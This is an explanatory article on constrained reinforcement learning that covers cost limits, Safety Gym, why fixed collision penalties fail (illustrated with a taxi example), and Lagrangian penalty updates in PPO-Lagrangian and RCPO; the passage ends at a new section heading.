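# Constrained reinforcement learning: permitted violation rates and penalties adjusted during training

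## What does it mean to give a learning agent a permitted rate of violations?

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured harm, such as the number of collisions, under a limit. The designer sets the limit before training starts, and the training algorithm searches for the behaviour that brings the most reward within it. The limit is usually above zero, so the designer states in advance how many collisions are acceptable.

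### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, for how good the result was. A series of steps from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the agent can take different actions in the same state.

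The environment can also behave randomly, so two episodes under the same policy can have different returns. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course by the AI company, writes this as J(π), where π is the policy.

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than the policy averages from that state, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch of experience for several rounds of adjustment but removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% in the best-scoring version) from its value at the start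 of the batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The average was negative because of one task where the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

The agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it, whether the mistake is harmless or dangerous. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory, where some of the things it might try would damage the plant or injure people nearby. In a simulator, such mistakes do no harm. Engineers can put a barrier around a real arm, or cut its power when someone comes close, but these physical measures are not enough for a system that operates in many different conditions. Researchers call the general difficulty the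 safe exploration problem.

### The cost as a second signal

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, explains the constrained approach with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start and keeps it fixed. If the pay per trip is high enough, the policy that earns the most may be a reckless one, as the next section explains. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine for as long as the car collides too often, until reckless driving is no longer profitable.

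People can debate a permitted collision rate without knowing how the designer scaled the car's rewards. Two collisions in a thousand trips means the same thing to an engineer, an insurer and a pedestrian, whereas a penalty of 40 units could be severe or trivial depending on that scale.

For this to work, collisions have to reach the algorithm as a number of their own. If the designer subtracts the fine from the pay at every step and passes on only the balance, a reckless car with many fares and a careful car with few can look identical. So the environment returns two numbers at each step t: a reward r_t for progress on the task and a cost c_t for anything unsafe. Adding up each of them over an episode and averaging over episodes gives an expected return, J_r(π), and an expected cost, J_c(π). The problem is then:

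maximise J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the episodes that policy π produces, T is the last step of the episode, and d is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. When there are several kinds of harm, Achiam and colleagues give each its own cost and limit, and a feasible policy must meet every limit.

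The full model of states, actions, reward, costs and limits is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The standard reference for the model is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can optimise one while keeping the others within bounds. The engineering problems it considers include flow and service control in a single-server queue. If a problem is finite and the designer already knows its transition probabilities, linear programming (a routine method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the best policy. A walking robot with a camera has effectively endless states, and its designer doesn't know the transition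 probabilities. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues wrote that methods for high-dimensional control were still lacking.

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), three OpenAI researchers, proposed in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They did not argue for any particular algorithm. They argued that a designer should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints are the natural way to specify it because safety engineers already think in terms of keeping a system away from hazardous conditions. They also expected a learned cost to transfer between tasks better than a learned reward does, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

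Ray and colleagues gave another reason for using a limit instead of a second objective to minimise. They argued that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a temperature or a mechanical load. It is harder to accept for collisions, because each additional collision makes the outcome worse, however few there are. The paper's own scoring is also somewhat at odds with the argument, since it ranks the training run with fewer unsafe steps higher when two runs both end within the limit with equal returns.

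The definition is still in use. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states it with almost the same notation as the earlier papers.

A limit on total cost has to be on the same scale as the sum it bounds. Many theoretical treatments discount the future, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1, while many practical tasks limit the plain sum over an episode. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to about 100 over a long episode, compared with 1,000 for the plain sum over 1,000 steps. If each step with unsafe contact has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 would allow unsafe contact on about a quarter of the steps under discounting (assuming a steady rate), and on one step in forty without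 it.

### Safety Gym

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper. Each environment gives one of three simulated robots a task in a cluttered space. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs with three controls in each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. In the Goal task the robot travels to a series of marked positions, in Button it presses a series of highlighted buttons, and in Push it moves a box to a series of positions. The reward includes a bonus for getting closer to the target, which makes learning easier.

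The cost comes from the clutter. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter. Vases are light blocks that it should not touch, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it has to avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. In the benchmark experiments, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot is doing anything penalised and 0 otherwise. Touching two vases at once therefore adds the same cost as touching one, and 25 steps spent in a hazard add up to the same total as 25 separate one-step contacts.

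Three robots and three tasks make nine combinations, each with three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and tests whether an agent can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some clutter and level 2 has dense clutter, and these two levels across the nine combinations make up the 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path.

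The costs cover only what the designer chose to penalise. Level 1 of the Goal task contains a vase and level 1 of Push contains a pillar, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting either, however often it does so.

Safety Gym supplies the costs but no limit; Ray and colleagues regard the limit as the business of whoever designs the system. For their own experiments they set d = 25 in every environment. All episodes last 1,000 steps, so the limit works out at

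25 / 1,000 = 0.025,

or unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps on average. Later papers that test on these environments often inherit the number, and it is worth having a feel for its size. The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps. A run that sat exactly at the limit from start to finish would include 250,000 unsafe steps, and for Doggo, which trained for 100 million, the figure is 2.5 million. In a simulator that is harmless, and 25 makes sense as a test of whether an algorithm can hit a target. As a safety standard for a machine near people it would be absurd, and the paper does not offer it as one.

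### What the limit leaves open

The constraint bounds an average over episodes. Suppose one policy makes unsafe contact on exactly 25 steps in every episode, while another has no violations in 39 out of 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other one inside a hazard. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both are feasible, and the algorithm will select whichever has the higher return. The average also covers different layouts, so a policy can stay within the limit by having few violations in open rooms and many in crowded ones.

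*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process that should stay below a maximum temperature. The CMDP does not prohibit any single excursion above the maximum and gives only a statistical guarantee. A later section covers stricter constraints, such as limits on the probability of a very bad episode.

Any limit above zero permits some violations by design. An agent that averages 20 unsafe steps per episode under a limit of 25 can take five more, and if those steps increase reward, the best feasible policy takes them. A limit of exactly zero can express a ban, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode is free of violations. An algorithm may still be unable to find a useful policy under that limit. A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't measure severity.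 Brushing a vase and ramming it at full speed both count as 1 unless the designer defines a finer-grained cost.

The limit applies to the final policy, not to the training that produces it. An agent can exceed 25 for most of its training and still end up with a policy that solves the problem as stated. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to achieve or even measure safe exploration, even though safe exploration was their reason for proposing it. They add that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This may not matter for a policy that a company trains in simulation before deploying it, but it is most of the problem for the factory arm.

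To address this, they separately measure the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps over the whole of training. Suppose an agent trained in 1,000-step episodes averages 75 unsafe steps per episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second. The final policy is within the limit of 25, but the cost rate is 0.0475, nearly double the 0.025 it would be if the agent had averaged 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout.

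The paper acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses. A much longer run can dilute a bad start, and a run whose cost varies widely between episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although most people would strongly prefer the steady one.

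## Why does a fixed penalty produce agents that accept collisions?

A fixed penalty for collisions is subtracted from the agent's reward, so the agent avoids a collision if the penalty is larger than the reward it could gain by taking the risk, and accepts it otherwise. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car can do better by driving recklessly if each trip earns enough. Adding numbers to this example shows the penalty at which the behaviour changes, and that no penalty reliably produces certain collision rates a designer might want.

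### A taxi with three ways to spend the day

Suppose an agent runs a taxi and chooses each morning how to spend the day. If it drives carefully, it completes 8 trips and has 0.1 collisions on average, or one every ten days. If it drives recklessly, it completes 12 trips and has 1.1 collisions. It can also stay parked, earn nothing and hit nothing. Each trip pays 10, and each collision costs a fine f that the designer sets before training. The average daily income after fines is:

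careful: 80 − 0.1f

reckless: 120 − 1.1f

parked: 0

A reckless day brings in 40 more than a careful one and causes one more collision, so reckless driving is more profitable when the fine is under 40. Careful driving is more profitable than parking until 0.1f reaches 80, at a fine of 800. The agent therefore drives recklessly when the fine is below 40, drives carefully when it is between 40 and 800, and parks when it is above 800.

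| | Pay 10, fine 30 | Pay 10, fine 50 | Pay 10, fine 900 | Pay 20, fine 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 77 | **75** | −10 | 155 |
| Reckless | **87** | 65 | −870 | **185** |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

The last column shows what happens when the pay per trip doubles. A reckless day now brings in 80 more than a careful one, so the threshold moves from 40 to 80. The fine of 50 is now too low to keep the taxi careful, and collisions rise from 0.1 a day to 1.1, even though the roads and the fine haven't changed. The right fine depends on the pay, so anyone who changes the reward for another reason, such as to make a task easier to learn, may also change how many collisions the agent will accept.

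### A limit of 0.3 collisions a day

Suppose the designer permits 0.3 collisions a day and looks for a fine that produces this rate. Any fine below 40 leads to 1.1 collisions a day, and any fine between 40 and 800 leads to 0.1. At exactly 40, a careful day and a reckless day both earn 76 after fines, so the agent is indifferent between the two and any mixture of them. It might average 0.3 collisions a day, but it could just as well average 1.1.

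The best policy within the limit is one particular mixture. If the agent drives recklessly on a share p of days and carefully on the others, it averages 0.1 + p collisions and earns 80 + 40p before fines. The limit requires 0.1 + p ≤ 0.3, so p can be at most 0.2. The agent does best by driving recklessly on 20% of days, which earns

80 + 40 × 0.2 = 88.

Parking on some days to allow more collisions on other days doesn't help. Each parked day gives up 80 in reward, and the 0.1 of a collision it frees allows extra reckless driving worth only 4.

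If the pay doubles, the designer can leave the limit unchanged. The best policy is still to drive recklessly on 20% of days, and it now earns 176. The penalty that makes reckless and careful driving equally good for the agent rises from 40 to 80, but the algorithm finds the new value during training.

In this example, a limit can also lead to more collisions than a fine. Over 1,000 days, a careful taxi has about 100 collisions. A taxi with a limit of 0.3 collisions a day uses its full allowance, so it has about 300 and earns 8,000 more. A fine of 50 would have kept the number at about 100, because it applies to every collision, including those the limit permits. A limit as loose as 1.5 collisions a day has no effect, and the taxi drives recklessly every day, as it would with no fine.

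### Why the designer cannot work out the penalty in advance

The taxi's threshold of 40 can be found with one subtraction because the example lists what each way of driving earns and how often it ends in a collision. A robot's designer has no such list and must train a policy to find out what it earns and how much harm it does. One of Ray and colleagues' two arguments against fixed penalties is that there is no way to work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety, and check the answer, before running the learning algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

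Ray and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which these problems occurred in practice. One, by Achiam and colleagues, compares fixed penalties with a method that calculates a new penalty at every update. In one of its tasks, Ant-Circle, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controls earns reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10 units. The safe area is a strip that extends only 3 units to either side of the centre, so most of the circle is off limits. Each step outside the strip has a cost of 1, to which the researchers added a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would leave the strip within the next 20 steps. The cost limit was 10.

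The fixed-penalty runs subtracted the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight of 1, 5 or 50, and trained with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and accumulated what the paper calls "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own method, which was given the cost limit instead of a weight, brought the cost close to 10 while the robot still earned reward.

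The experiment tested only three weights, and a weight of 2 or 3 might still have worked. But the useful range can be narrow, since the robot ignored the boundary at one weight and did nothing useful at a weight five times larger.

The failure at a weight of 5 also differs from the taxi that parks because its fine is above 800. Running inside the strip earns reward with little penalty, so doing nothing was probably not the best policy, even at that weight. More likely, the penalty made the robot give up running before it had learned to do it well. The same could happen to a taxi. Suppose a beginner manages only 4 trips a day, with one collision, however it tries to drive. It earns 40 − f, so at a fine of 50 it loses 10 each day it drives. It may learn to stay parked, although careful driving would earn 75 a day once it learned how. A fine below 40 would keep the beginner driving but make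 the skilled driver reckless, so with these numbers no fixed fine suits both stages of learning.

When a penalty turns out to be wrong, the designer has to choose another and train again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measured how much work this can be. Their experiments come from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples and does not explore, but choosing the penalty weight is the same problem. In one experiment, they wanted a network to work with at least half of its parameters removed. They started with one penalty weight that removed too many parameters and one that removed too few, then repeatedly halved the interval between them. It took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target without removing more than necessary.

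In their other test, a classifier had to assign one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When the weight was adjusted during training instead, they had to choose how fast it moved. They tried the same 20 values for that speed, and 15 of them hit the target. At the target, the adjusted method classified 84% of examples correctly, while the nearest fixed weight reached 74%. According to a footnote in the paper, a finer search would probably have found a fixed weight that worked, somewhere between 1 and 2.15. The result is fairly convincing evidence that adjusting the weight reduces the effort of searching, at least on small problems like this one.

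### The collisions that happen during training

Ray and colleagues also argue that even when the designer guesses the penalty correctly, a fixed penalty may lead to a safe policy without preventing harm during training. Suppose the taxi's fine is 50, and the agent has two collisions a day for 200 days before it settles into careful driving. By then it has caused 400 collisions, as many as a careful taxi would cause in 4,000 days.

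According to Ray and colleagues, constraints solve both problems, provided that the agent also satisfies them while it explores. A limit on the final policy alone would allow the same 400 collisions, but it gives an algorithm a standard that it can also try to meet at every update. Later sections examine whether algorithms succeed in practice. The Ant-Circle results do not settle this, because Achiam and colleagues' findings about fixed penalties mostly concern how hard it is to choose one.

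### Is one reward function enough?

The opposing view is that the taxi's designer wrote a poor reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, a designer who wants few collisions should express that in the reward and doesn't need a separate limit. Ray and colleagues use the hypothesis for a different purpose, arguing that if rewards can describe any goal, costs can describe a very wide range of things to avoid.

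The taxi example gives this view some support. Suppose the operator pays 50 in repairs and compensation for each collision, and this covers all the harm. Then subtracting 50 per collision from the fares gives exactly what the operator wants to maximise. When fares double, more collisions are worth paying for, and the switch to reckless driving is the correct response. Under a limit, the implied price of a collision would rise from 40 to 80 just because fares went up, even though each collision does no more harm than before. People who believe that each collision has a price that could in principle be worked out have good reason to prefer the single reward. A limit makes more sense if the permitted rate comes from outside, for instance from a licence, or if nobody can agree on a price. Ramirez and colleagues similarly recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold,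 and constraints for requirements that are not negotiable.

Subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward and training an ordinary learning algorithm on the result can fail to solve a constrained problem, even with the optimal penalty weight. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls the assumption that this always works the scalarization fallacy. An optimal weight exists for every constrained problem of the kind he considers. But an ordinary problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, and in some constrained problems every policy of that kind does worse than the best randomized policy. The combined reward cannot single out the randomized policy, because other policies score equally well.

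The taxi behaves as Szepesvári describes. At the optimal fine of 40, it earns 76 after fines whether it drives recklessly on 20% of days, every day or never. Driving recklessly every day breaks the limit, while always driving carefully forgoes income that the limit allows. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random with equal probability, any strategy breaks even on average, but only the equally random strategy still breaks even if the opponent is free to change. For the taxi, the opponent is whoever sets the fine, who should raise it if the taxi is reckless every day, lower it if the taxi is always careful, and leave it unchanged only if 20% of days are reckless.

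The argument depends on allowing mixtures, which Szepesvári admits can be hard to defend. He names autonomous driving as one such case. A company whose cars behave differently according to a random draw will face questions about accountability. If the taxi has to drive the same way every day, the best policy within the limit is careful driving, and any fine between 40 and 800 produces it. A designer who finds a value in that range therefore gets the same policy from a fixed fine as from the limit.

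Whether a fixed fine works also depends on what other ways of driving are available. Suppose the taxi could also drive briskly, with 10 trips and 0.3 collisions a day. Any fine between 25 and 100 would then select brisk driving, and the taxi would meet the limit exactly. But suppose brisk driving completes only 8.5 trips. It earns 85, more than careful driving, and would be the best choice within the limit for a taxi that cannot mix ways of driving. The agent prefers it to careful driving only if the fine is below 25, and to reckless driving only if the fine is above 43.75, so no fixed fine selects it.

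Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a very small optimisation problem. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, the point where sin x just reaches the limit. With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes

minimise cos x + c sin x.

If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is at its largest. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse. The minimum therefore jumps from one end to the other at c = 1, as the taxi's best policy changes at 40, and no weight gives arcsin ε. In general, a weighted sum can reach only points on the outer edge of the trade-off between the two quantities, and the 8.5-trip taxi sits in a dent in that edge.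 A designer would have to know the trade-off near the limit to tell whether a real problem has such a dent there, and the paper notes that this means solving the constrained problem first.

A single reward function can still produce the constrained solution if it depends on more information. Suppose the taxi works a five-day week, and its reward includes a fine of 50 from Monday to Thursday and no fine on Friday. The agent drives carefully for four days and recklessly on the fifth, averaging 0.3 collisions and earning 88 a day before fines. But the designer had to know beforehand that the agent should drive recklessly one day in five, and had to let it see the calendar. This is consistent with Szepesvári's claim, which is only that a constrained problem cannot in general be turned into an ordinary one with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue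 and colleagues, 2021) states a similar result for a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. No reward that depends only on the state and action, and stays the same over time, can express all the problems in that class. The result does not cover rewards that change during training.

In practice, the dispute is often less about whether a suitable reward exists than about whether anyone can write it down. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues quote the reward hypothesis alongside cases from OpenAI and the games company Ubisoft in which agents behaved in ways nobody had foreseen. Constraints do not remove this difficulty. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem. They reply that methods for learning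 rewards from human judgements can also learn costs.

They also reject keeping a single reward and making the agent cautious about its total, for example by requiring the return to stay above some minimum. In the taxi example, with a fine of 50, a day with 12 trips and one collision brings in 70. A day with 7 trips and no collision also brings in 70, so a rule based only on the total treats the two days alike.

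Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability that would hold even if the right penalty were easy to find. A limit is a claim that others can check, and loosening it is a visible decision. If the taxi's designer raises the limit from 0.3 to 1.1 collisions a day, anyone who reads the specification can object. Lowering the fine from 50 to 35 can pass for routine tuning, even though it also results in 1.1 collisions a day. The operator can still count the collisions afterwards, but has no stated number to compare them with. This seems a stronger reason for a limit than the impossibility proofs, because it does not depend on the shape of the trade-off or on whether the agent may randomise.

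Szepesvári criticizes scalarization and finds the reward hypothesis too limiting for problems with constraints, but he still recommends that researchers prioritize simpler problems with a single reward. He reasons that the methods for these problems carry over to constrained ones, because an ordinary gradient-based algorithm can improve the policy on a weighted combination of reward and cost while a separate process keeps changing the weights.

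## How is the penalty adjusted during training?

The usual rule raises the penalty after each batch of training in which the agent exceeds its cost limit, and lowers it after each batch in which the agent stays below the limit. The penalty's weight, called the multiplier and written λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. The rule comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, so researchers call this kind of training the Lagrangian method.

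### From a limit to a price

The constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest return J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d. The Lagrangian puts both parts into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracketed term is the policy's cost minus the limit d. A policy's score falls by λ for each unit of cost above the limit and rises by λ for each unit below it. For a given λ, the best policy is the same as under a penalty of λ on every unit of cost, because the two scores differ only by the constant λd. The limit therefore affects the policy only through the algorithm's choice of λ.

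Ray and colleagues write the constrained problem in this form:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

This describes a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy is below the limit, any positive λ would increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals the return. The agent therefore avoids every policy that exceeds the limit and chooses among the rest by return alone, which is the original problem.

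An infinite price would teach a learning agent nothing, so in practice the two sides take turns with small moves. The algorithm improves the policy a little at the current λ, then moves λ a little in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so lowering L means adding a multiple of the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is the step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Alternating between updates to the agent and the penalty finds the right answer only if it doesn't matter which of the two is chosen first. The next section covers when that holds.

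### A taxi that chooses its speed

Suppose a taxi can drive at any speed v. It earns 12v and has v² collisions a day, and the limit is 4 collisions a day. The best speed within the limit is 2, which earns 24. But the taxi is trained only with a penalty of λ per collision, so it maximises 12v − λv². Each small increase in speed adds 12 in earnings and 2v collisions per unit of speed, so the best speed is where 12 = 2λv. That gives v = 6/λ and 36/λ² collisions.

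With λ starting at 2 and η = 0.1, the updates go as follows:

| λ | Speed | Collisions | Excess over 4 | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2.50 | 2.40 | 5.76 | 1.76 | 2.68 |
| 2.68 | 2.24 | 5.03 | 1.03 | 2.78 |
| 2.78 | 2.16 | 4.66 | 0.66 | 2.84 |

The steps get smaller as the excess does, and λ approaches 3, where the taxi drives at a speed of 2 and has exactly the 4 collisions permitted. If λ started at 4, the taxi would at first drive at 1.5 and have 2.25 collisions, and λ would fall towards 3 because this is below the limit.

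Each increase in λ is the step size η times an excess that has already happened. For λ to rise from 2 to 3 with η = 0.1, the taxi must have a total of (3 − 2)/0.1 = 10 collisions above its limit. With η = 0.05, it must have 20. This is a reason to prefer a large step size, but one that is too large makes λ overshoot.

If the pay doubles to 24v, the taxi's best speed becomes v = 12/λ. With λ still at 3, the taxi speeds up to 4 and has 16 collisions. The same rule then raises λ to 4.2, 4.62 and 4.89, and λ continues towards 6, where the best speed is 2 again. While λ rises, the taxi has a total of 30 collisions above its limit.

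Convergence is also slower after the pay rise. Near the end, each update closes about 13% of the remaining gap, compared with 27% before, and the designer would have to double η to restore the old pace. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the general case in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the final λ by the same constant. For training to run as before, the starting value of λ and the step size must also be multiplied by that constant.

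They tested this on a Safety Gym task by scaling the rewards up and down by a factor of 10, and the training runs differed greatly. They then rescaled the cost part of each policy update so that reward and cost had equal influence at λ = 1. With this change, the runs were almost identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales.

The floor at zero matters when a limit is loose. Suppose the pay is 12v again, the taxi has a top speed of 5, and the limit is 30 collisions, more than the taxi can cause even at top speed. From λ = 2, the slack of 21 would lower λ to −0.1, and the taxi would earn a bonus for colliding. The floor stops λ at zero, so the taxi drives at top speed, as it would with no limit.

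### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The taxi responds perfectly to each new price. A neural network moves only part of the way before the price changes again. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues included among their baselines, makes one price change and one round of PPO for each batch of experience. In outline:

```
choose the limit d, the step size η and a starting λ
repeat:
    run the policy for a batch of episodes
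    C   ← average total cost per episode
    λ   ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))
    A_r ← reward advantages, using the reward value network
    A_c ← cost advantages, using the cost value network
    A   ← (A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ)
    update the policy with PPO, using A
    refit the two value networks to the batch
```

Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps (30 episodes) for the Point and Car robots and twice that for Doggo. The average cost C is therefore an estimate from a few dozen episodes, so λ changes with chance differences in the room layouts as well as with real changes in behaviour.

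*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) starts λ at 1 and uses η = 0.035. If a batch averages 45 unsafe steps per episode under a limit of 25, the rule raises λ from 1 to 1 + 0.035 × 20 = 1.7.

The algorithm then works out which actions to encourage. A value network predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards. An action's reward advantage A_r estimates how much more reward it led to than the policy averages from that state, and its cost advantage A_c does the same for cost. The algorithm combines them as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). Suppose a robot takes a shortcut through a hazard, with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so PPO makes the shortcut more likely. At λ = 1.7 it is (3 − 3.4)/2.7, or about −0.15, so PPO makes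 the shortcut less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ controls the size of the update without changing how the actions rank, because it shrinks every combined advantage by the same factor. Without it, a λ of 99 would multiply the cost advantages by 99, and Stooke and colleagues warn that such large changes to the network can destabilise learning. With the division, the weights on reward and cost are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which always sum to 1. At λ = 3, they are a quarter and three quarters.

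Stooke and colleagues use separate value networks for reward and cost because λ can change quickly. Suppose the policy can expect a further reward of 10 and a further cost of 4 from some state. A single network trained on reward minus λ times cost would learn to predict 6 at λ = 1. If λ then rises to 2, the correct value is 2, and the network is wrong until it has trained on new data. With two networks that predict 10 and 4, the value can be calculated for any λ. Changing λ doesn't by itself make their predictions wrong, though changes in the policy still do.

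Implementations differ in details. Stooke and colleagues apply PPO's limit on policy changes to the reward and the cost separately and then combine the two gradients, instead of combining the advantages first. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, places the λ update after the policy update in its description but before it in its list of function calls. The order probably matters little because λ changes only once per batch.

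More importantly, the λ update and the policy update can measure cost differently. Stooke and colleagues adjust λ using the undiscounted total cost per episode, which is the quantity the designer limited. The policy update uses advantages, which usually discount future costs, by a factor of 0.99 per step in Spoor and colleagues' settings, so harm that an action causes hundreds of steps later hardly counts against it. If this makes the policy update understate the harm, the measured total stays above the limit, and λ keeps rising to compensate.

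The designer still has to choose η and the starting λ. According to OmniSafe, results are sensitive to both: if either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, it may break the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that starting λ at its final value doesn't remove the problem, because each update only partly optimises the policy. The λ needed to keep the agent within the limit also changes as the agent gets better at earning reward.

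### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

An earlier, simpler design uses a single value network. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains an ordinary algorithm on the result. RCPO can reuse almost any existing reinforcement learning code because it adds only the rule that adjusts λ.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is designed to handle limits that are not sums of costs, such as a limit on a robot's average motor torque over an episode. A value network normally learns from a recursive relation, in which the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. An average over an episode doesn't satisfy this relation. RCPO therefore trains the policy and its value network on a discounted sum of torque penalties, as a substitute for the average, and adjusts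 the penalty weight λ using the measured average torque.

The value network learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly constant while each faster one learns. The method also requires that wherever the policy can't reduce the discounted penalty any further, it is within the real limit. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot that applies no torque, which has the lowest possible penalty and also satisfies the limit.

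The first test of RCPO was on a small grid, where a rover must reach a goal and the shorter routes pass more rocks. The probability of a crash was limited to 1% in one experiment and 50% in another. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that used only the outcomes of whole episodes, without a value network.

In the main experiments, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average torque under 25%, to make their motors last longer. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with PPO at four fixed penalty weights: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO's result with that of the best fixed weight that met the limit.

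| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Best fixed weight within the limit | Its torque | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

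The benefit of adjusting the penalty is clearest in HalfCheetah. A fixed weight of 0.00001 left its torque at 40.8%, and a fixed weight of 0.1 kept it from earning any reward, while RCPO ended near the limit with a good reward. But the experiments included no fixed weights between those two, so a designer who tried a few more values might have done about as well.

RCPO also finished slightly above the 25% limit on three of the six robots, which the paper describes as near feasible. On Walker2d, PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO. A method that found the best policy within the limit would have matched that result, so the penalty seems to have hindered learning to walk on this robot.

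### Reusing stored experience

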